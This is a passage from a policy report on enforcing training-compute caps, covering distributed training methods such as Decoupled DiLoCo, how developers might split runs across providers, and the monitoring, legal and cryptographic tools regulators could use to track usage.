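The sites communicate once every H steps, so they synchronise about H times less often. However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that combining separately trained copies can lose some of what each one learned. It also cites earlier work in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

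The original method made every site wait for the slowest one. A team at Google removed that wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Separate groups of chips, called learners, send pieces of the model to a central synchroniser, which combines what has arrived and continues without the rest.

The team divided its training among eight learners and matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In its longest test, it trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training, and 58.8 on image tests, against 58.7. The learners needed about 100 times less bandwidth. The team used only about a thousand real chips, and simulated the paper's results for more than a million.

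Mixing faster and slower chips made the learners harder to synchronise. When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When it waited for just one, the chips did useful work 100% of the time, but the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short, adjustable wait kept the chips fully busy and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

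### How large these runs have been

The largest published run of this type produced *Covenant-72B* (2026), a language model with about 72 billion parameters. Participants trained it over ordinary internet connections and could join or leave during the run. The project reports that the model is broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in single data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

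The table uses the formula of six operations per parameter per token for the two Google runs.

| | Parameters | Who took part | FLOP | Share of a 10^26 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, largest dense model | 9 billion | 8 learners | 7.6 × 10^21 | 0.008% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, longest test | 5 billion | 8 learners | 3 × 10^22 | 0.03% |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | Changing group of participants | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.5% |
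| Running example | Not specified | 3 providers | 10^26 | 100% |

This report has only second-hand accounts of two other runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a Decoupled DiLoCo run with 12 billion parameters in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It says the model matched one trained in a single data centre, but Google's paper claims such a match only for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Ansari mentions the start-up Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run, which synchronised its sites every 38 minutes. He also cites Kryś and colleagues' finding that start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents.

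The 60,000 chips in the running example could do all of Covenant-72B's computation in less than six hours. Ansari quotes Kryś and colleagues as saying it is unclear how far low-communication training can keep up with the largest models. But published runs may understate what is possible, because three large, well-connected data centres are easier to coordinate than many scattered participants.

A developer that wanted to exceed its cap could do nine tenths of a 10^26 FLOP training run openly and hide the rest, but the hidden tenth would still be 10^25 FLOP, about 21 times the computation used for Covenant-72B.

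The registry would charge an honest developer for every operation in a split run, including any that the averaging wasted. If a split run needed 10% more computation to produce an equally good model, the developer would need a cap of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26.

### Would evasion take more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to hide a large training run by splitting it among providers. A model that clearly improves on its predecessors usually needs about ten times as much computation. If the reporting threshold is set slightly above the computation used to train the largest existing models, the next generation will exceed it about tenfold. The developer would then need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one. Few companies could supply that much computing power, and using so many without being noticed would be even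 harder.

The number depends on a simple ratio:

Providers needed > computation for the run ÷ threshold at each provider

The table applies it to several runs. The last column assumes that each provider supplies an equal share over 90 days, at 40% utilisation.

| Run (FLOP) | Threshold at each provider | Providers needed | H100s at each provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10^26 | 11 | 30,000 |
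| 3.7 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 4 | 30,000 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 2 | 20,000 |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 11 | 3,000 |

The argument works for the first row, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP may no longer be above current models. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Ansari cites a finding that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months. If that pace continued from GPT-5, a leading model would have passed 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2025 and reached about 3.7 × 10^26 by November 2026. These figures are extrapolated from one estimate, and a particular model could use much more or less.

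On those figures, a developer would need four providers to match today's leading models and 38 to train something ten times larger. So a fixed threshold makes splitting harder for the most ambitious developer, but does much less to stop one that wants a model slightly above the limit. The gains from reasoning training described earlier suggest that a better model doesn't always need ten times the computation.

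The claim that few providers are large enough to serve a very large training run is harder to test. In 2024, Heim and colleagues named nine of the largest cloud and technology companies, including Meta, which uses most of its computing power itself. They also looked at the privacy policies of smaller specialists such as CoreWeave and Lambda Labs. They didn't count the companies that could serve a run of that size.

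The answer for 2026 depends on how many companies could offer one customer 30,000 H100s, or 15,000 chips that are twice as fast, not on market share. The number of such companies has probably grown, since newer chips do more work and several governments were already planning more domestic capacity in 2024. Assuming that there are still fewer than eleven would be risky.

Under a shared cap, a developer needs only one provider outside the scheme to exceed the cap, and may want only a little extra computation. An extra 20% above the example's cap would take about 6,500 H100s running for 90 days.

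### Watching the rate as well as the total

Heim and colleagues want providers to record how fast a customer uses computation as well as how much it uses. A developer that needs 10^26 FLOP in 90 days must average 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation. Providers could investigate any customer above that rate, even if its total use is still low.

Suppose the developer rents 60,000 chips from A for 16 days, then does the same with B and then C. Each provider supplies only about a third of the 10^26 FLOP, but each sees a rate of 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly twice the warning level.

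If the developer instead rents 20,000 chips from each provider at the same time, each provider sees only 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s and raises no warning. Monitoring the rate at each provider therefore catches a run split over time much better than one split across providers at once. The authority could lower the warning level to 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but that would also flag any customer keeping about 12,600 H100s busy, including companies that only run chatbots.

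A registry could also compare the rate with the licence application, which would say how many chips the developer planned to use and for how long. If the charges from A and B fell by half while the project stayed on schedule, the authority could ask where the rest of the work was happening. The drop might have an innocent explanation, such as a more efficient training method.

### Connecting the pieces of a run

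The registry could give each run its own identifier, separate from the licence number, because a developer may do several runs under one licence. Every provider would put this identifier in its usage records. The developer would add the training steps that each record covered, since providers normally can't see them.

Suppose provider A's last record shows the run stopping at step 40,000, and provider C's first record shows it resuming at step 70,000. The registry has no charge for the 30,000 steps in between. A dishonest developer could renumber the steps or omit the identifier, so auditors would still have to check parts of the run against saved copies of the model.

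Decoupled DiLoCo already produces some of the information an auditor would need. Each learner regularly sends the synchroniser the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed since its last update. The system can also log a run so that engineers can replay it. An auditor could match each learner in the log to a provider's charges and investigate any learner without one.

Records of data entering and leaving a site can also help link the parts of a split training run. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to exchange little data with outside networks, so regular heavy traffic during training would be a reason to ask questions.

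The transfers can be large. The parameters of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and would take about 22 minutes to send over a link of 5 gigabits per second. But a backup or a new dataset can be just as large, and low-communication training reduces the traffic. Ansari also reports that Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably disguise the pattern. An inspector can use traffic records to decide whether to investigate, but not to work out how much to charge.

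### What the developer would have to declare

Heim and colleagues describe a process in which customers declare what they will use large groups of chips for. The provider compares the declaration with technical data and follows up when the two don't fit. A metered licence could ask for more than any one provider needs to know, including:

- every provider and data centre the developer uses for the project, whether or not it participates in the scheme
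- any other company that trains models or generates data for the project
- the model that training started from, and the computation already used on it

The duty to declare would apply to the developer, so it could cover work in a country whose providers send no reports. The authority might not discover a false declaration, but if it did, it could punish the developer without proving that the arrangement was designed to avoid the cap.

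The finished model provides a partial check. Suppose it has 500 billion parameters and the developer says it trained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 10^26 FLOP. If A and B have charged only 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP between them, about a third of the computation was not charged. The check works no matter where the uncharged computation took place.

An inspector with access to the model could count its parameters, but the developer could understate the number of training tokens. The check also covers only that model's training, so it would miss a teacher model or data bought from another company. To find those, the authority would have to examine contracts and payments.

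### Private data centres and countries outside the scheme

A developer's own data centre can be missing from the registry even if it is in the same country as the authority. The simplest remedy is to make owners of large data centres register as providers. Heim and colleagues suggest tying compliance to an operating licence or to the right to buy advanced chips. They liken regulating companies that supply their own computing power to regulating corporations that run their own banks.

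Registering only the largest sites would leave gaps. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might work together on a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would need about 585 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, but in 90 days they could add computing equal to 15% of the example's cap. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips and inspectors can follow the chips from the factory.

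Avellar and Grunewald describe one way to locate a chip after it is sold. The chip answers a signal from a trusted server, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. They rate the method as highly effective, although operators might distort the delays. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. Such checks could show that a licensed developer had 20,000 chips at a site that had never reported to the registry, but not what those chips were doing.

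The authority can't order a provider in a non-participating country to report. Heim and colleagues fear that customers would move to places with weaker rules, and that some governments might encourage them, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes. They suggest a "club" in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that adopted the oversight scheme. Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls remain useful even if training becomes more distributed.

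Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such a club could damage the American chip industry, and that it would work only while its members kept their lead in chipmaking. Ansari cites a game-theory study in which Yoon and colleagues found that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's own chip development, and that lenient ones allow evasion to continue. A ban on new sales would also leave a country with the chips it already had. If provider C had bought its 20,000 H100s before the scheme began, it could still perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP every 73 days.

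Ansari discusses a more basic objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computation is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling distributed computing in general. This is a strong argument against trying to find every possible training run, but a weaker one against licensing a known developer, because the authority can examine that developer's staff, accounts and finished models. A developer that never applied for a licence would have no allowance to charge, and the authority would have to find it through its chips, its electricity use or someone who worked there.

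## Can providers in different countries report usage without exposing the customer?

A developer may not want others to know how fast it is using up its licence. In the example, provider C is in a different country from A and B, so a second government might see C's usage reports before the registry does. Even a report containing only a FLOP count would show how much computing the developer had done with C.

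### What a usage report gives away

A rival that saw the balance fall by 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP every day could work out that the developer was probably using about 60,000 H100s. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, those would cost nearly $2.9 million a day. A week without charges would suggest that something had gone wrong. When the charges stopped on day 49, the rival could start guessing the release date.

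Other providers would be more interested in who supplied the chips. If provider A knew that provider C had a third of the work, it could offer the developer a discount to move that share. Some providers also build their own AI models. Fist asks in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* whether a French AI laboratory would want its American cloud supplier to track the models it was developing, since the supplier is often a direct competitor.

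Fist was writing about a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's large training run, including the amount of computation, the expected start and end dates, and how the customer protected the model from theft. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), notes that reports would also have included the customer's name, source of payment, email addresses and IP addresses. A registry doesn't need most of this information to track usage against a cap.

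Foreign governments may want the information for strategic reasons. Heim and colleagues warn that states competing over AI would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through an oversight scheme. C's government could learn from C's reports when a valuable foreign model was in a data centre on its territory.

### Laws that restrict or compel disclosure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which Article 4 defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It would cover an engineer's name or email address, but usually not a FLOP count for a company's licence. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, although a provider may have other legal grounds for sending the data. The simplest way to avoid these restrictions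 is to keep personal data out of the reports.

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, cloud companies subject to US jurisdiction must obey valid orders for customer records they control, even if they store those records abroad. If an American company owned C, US investigators might obtain C's usage records this way. The Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel some orders that conflict with the laws of certain partner countries, but only orders for the contents of communications, not for usage records.

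A provider in China might be unable to send its records to the licensing authority, yet have to share them with its own government. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Heim and colleagues also point to the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies to assist Chinese intelligence work when told to.

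Governments can also withhold information on national security grounds. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If C also worked for its country's armed forces, the government might refuse to reveal the site's total computation, which inspectors would need in order to check for undeclared training.

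Competition law limits what providers can tell one another. Article 101 of the same treaty and section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibit anticompetitive agreements between companies, and exchanging recent sales figures for individual customers can break these rules. The risk is lower if each provider reports only to the registry and learns only whether it may reserve more computation.

The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips pushes companies to disclose more. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026), if a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that its chip supplier knows of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it as a warning sign if a company refuses or is unable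 to provide enough information. A data centre that obeyed a local secrecy law could therefore find it harder to buy chips.

Suppliers may also need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give them this information. A computation licence would have the same problem unless providers added reporting terms to their contracts before the training run began.

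### How much should governments see?

Lu uses the US Constitution to argue for strict limits. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but it usually doesn't cover information they voluntarily gave to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this exception to the numbers a caller dialled, which it distinguished from the contents of the call. Lu thinks usage logs are like the dialled numbers, while a customer's encrypted data is like the contents of the call.

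The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting data cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy, partly because encrypting a text is like translating it into another language. Lu replies that the US Supreme Court has since become more willing to protect digital records, as in its 2018 decision on mobile phone location data.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Lu expects courts to allow a requirement to report when a training run took place and how much computation it used, because these are plain facts. Courts might be stricter if providers had to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Lu thinks it would be unconstitutional to force providers to write software that breaks their own encryption. That question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to bypass an iPhone's security, but the courts never settled it.

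Lu recommends that governments request only objective usage figures and transaction records, but acknowledges that regulators would then learn less about the risks. These limits would keep the developer's code and data private, but the reports would still reveal the timing and size of its training run.

Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records on large domestic customers as well as foreign ones. These records could help investigators find who was responsible for an incident, and anonymous totals could show governments who has access to computing power. Heim and colleagues think the harm to privacy is limited because the scheme would cover only a few large companies, and the GDPR generally places fewer restrictions on company data.

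They also suggest that providers could report to the government only when they reasonably suspect a violation. That would protect most customers, but it would not work for a cap, because no single provider's share of the run would look suspicious.

For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that US providers could report to the customer's government, which might share some information with the US government. Under this arrangement, if the developer came from the same country as A and B, C would report to that country's government. C's own government would not need to receive the reports, though it might still be able to demand them.

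### Three ways to add up the total

| | One international registry | National registries | Cryptographic addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a provider sends | A usage record to the registry | A usage record to its national registry | Random-looking numbers to the other providers |
| Who sees C's figure | The international registry | C's national registry, and anyone who receives a total for C alone | Only C |
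| Who sees the combined total | The international registry | The national registries, if they exchange totals | The registry, or nobody |
| How a provider corrects an error | It sends a new record | Its national registry sends a new total | It submits a hidden adjustment |
| Main weakness | One leak could expose every licence | A national total may cover only one provider | Errors are hard to trace |

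An international registry would be the easiest to run because it could check for duplicates and manage reservations in one place. But every participating government would have to trust whoever ran it, and would probably want a treaty to protect the registry's records from the host country's courts.

National registries could keep the detailed records in their own countries and share only totals. The first country would report 1.37 × 10^24 FLOP a day for A and B together. The second would report 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP a day, which would reveal C's usage because C is the only provider there. The two registries would also need a shared balance of the computation left under the cap. Each could reserve a day's computation from it, then divide that amount among its own providers.

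The third arrangement uses *secure multiparty computation*, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their figures. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) describes a similar idea for electricity bills. A household's meter splits its hourly readings into pieces and sends the pieces to two independent servers. The servers together calculate the monthly bill, and the electricity company learns only the amount due.

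Suppose the cap is 10 units of 10^25 FLOP each, and providers A, B and C have supplied 3, 4 and 2 units. Each provider could split its figure into three numbers from 0 to 99. It picks the first two at random and chooses the third so that their sum, ignoring any hundreds, equals its figure. It then keeps one number and sends one to each of the other providers.

| | Number for A | Number for B | Number for C | Total, ignoring hundreds |
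|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplied 3 | 41 | 77 | 85 | 3 |
| B supplied 4 | 12 | 60 | 32 | 4 |
| C supplied 2 | 95 | 8 | 99 | 2 |
| Column total, ignoring hundreds | 48 | 45 | 16 | 9 |

Provider A receives 12 from B and 95 from C, but cannot work out their usage from these numbers. Each provider adds up its own column and sends the result to the registry. The registry calculates 48 + 45 + 16 = 109 and ignores the hundred, leaving 9. It learns that the developer has used 9 of its 10 units, but not how much each provider supplied.

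The registry should not share this total with the providers, since A and B could subtract their combined 7 units from it to work out how much was used elsewhere. The registry would still learn the size and timing of the run if it calculated the total every day.

The providers could also hide the total by keeping it split into pieces and using a longer calculation to compare it with the cap. The registry would then learn only whether a new reservation fits. If the cap is 10 units and the total is 9, A could reserve 1 more unit, but a later request from B for another unit would be refused.

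These answers could still let a provider work out the balance by requesting different amounts, so the registry might require the developer's signature on each request. The registry would also have to ask further questions to send warnings at 50% and 80% of the cap, and the dates of the answers would show how fast the developer was working.

These methods are not yet common. *CryptDough* (2026), which presents software for analysing data in this way, describes current applications as niche.

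### Correcting and auditing a hidden figure

Suppose B discovers that it used the wrong peak rate and supplied only 2 units, not 4. An ordinary registry would look at B's original record and its correction. With hidden figures, B could split 98 into three pieces and add them to the columns. Since 9 + 98 = 107, the total would become 7 after the registry dropped the hundred. The registry would see the total fall but could not tell whether B had corrected a mistake or erased 2 units of real work.

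Each provider could make its figures auditable by sending the registry a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody else can read the number inside, and the provider cannot change it later. In a dispute, an auditor could ask provider B to reveal its number for a particular day, then check it against B's invoices. If nobody knew which provider had made the mistake, the auditor might have to ask all three to reveal their numbers.

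Hiding the figures also makes breakdowns more disruptive. If C went offline before sending its column total, the registry would have only 48 and 45, and could learn nothing from them about the developer's usage. A and B might then be unable to renew their reservations. The providers could split their figures so that any two of them could recover the total, but then any two could also work together to uncover the third's figure.

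### Secret figures can still be false

If B supplied 4 units but entered 2, the registry would add the entries correctly but get a false total of 7. The commitment would show only that B had not changed its entry later. Someone would still have to check B's figure against physical evidence and business records.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that parts of that check could stay confidential if the data centre re-running the declared work told the authority only whether it was correct. The data centre would still need the developer's code, which they think could become as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons.

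Another possibility is the *trusted execution environment* in chips such as the H100, a protected area that can hide code and data even from the provider. Heim and colleagues say a customer might use it to prove facts about a training run, perhaps including the amount of computation, without revealing anything else. They cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully tested these techniques in commercial use.

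Equipment installed to check a provider could also be used to spy on it or shut it down. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides examine any monitoring devices and that any enforcement action require approval from several parties.

### Who could audit provider C?

The authority could give itself the power to inspect A and B, but C is outside its jurisdiction. Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar problem with tracking chips after a foreign company buys them. Without a formal agreement between governments, it may be impractical to get the company's records or inspect its buildings. The authority could still require the developer to use only providers that agree to audits in their contracts, if local law allows the audits.

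| Possible auditor | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The licensing authority's inspectors | They work directly for the authority | C's government has to let them in |
| C's national regulator | It can have legal power over C | It may want to protect a local company |
| A private auditor approved by both countries | It can combine local knowledge with some independence | The countries have to agree on standards and access |

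Avellar and Grunewald favour having accredited auditors with local expertise check business records, because some countries' records are hard to obtain and customers can falsify the copies they provide.

Auditors also need to confirm the identity of the people they meet. In the alleged smuggling scheme with replica servers, one defendant is accused of posing as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend collecting the names and credentials of company representatives in advance. Video inspections would save auditors the trip, but a company might use AI to fake the footage.

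A joint audit by C's regulator and a private auditor may be the most practical choice. Once C had committed to its figures, the authority could choose random days to check, and the auditors could report only whether the records for those days matched. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Such a body could also check that each country's auditors were doing their work properly.

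If provider C's government refused all audits, the authority could count every FLOP C reported as several FLOPs against the cap, or forbid the developer to use C under the licence.
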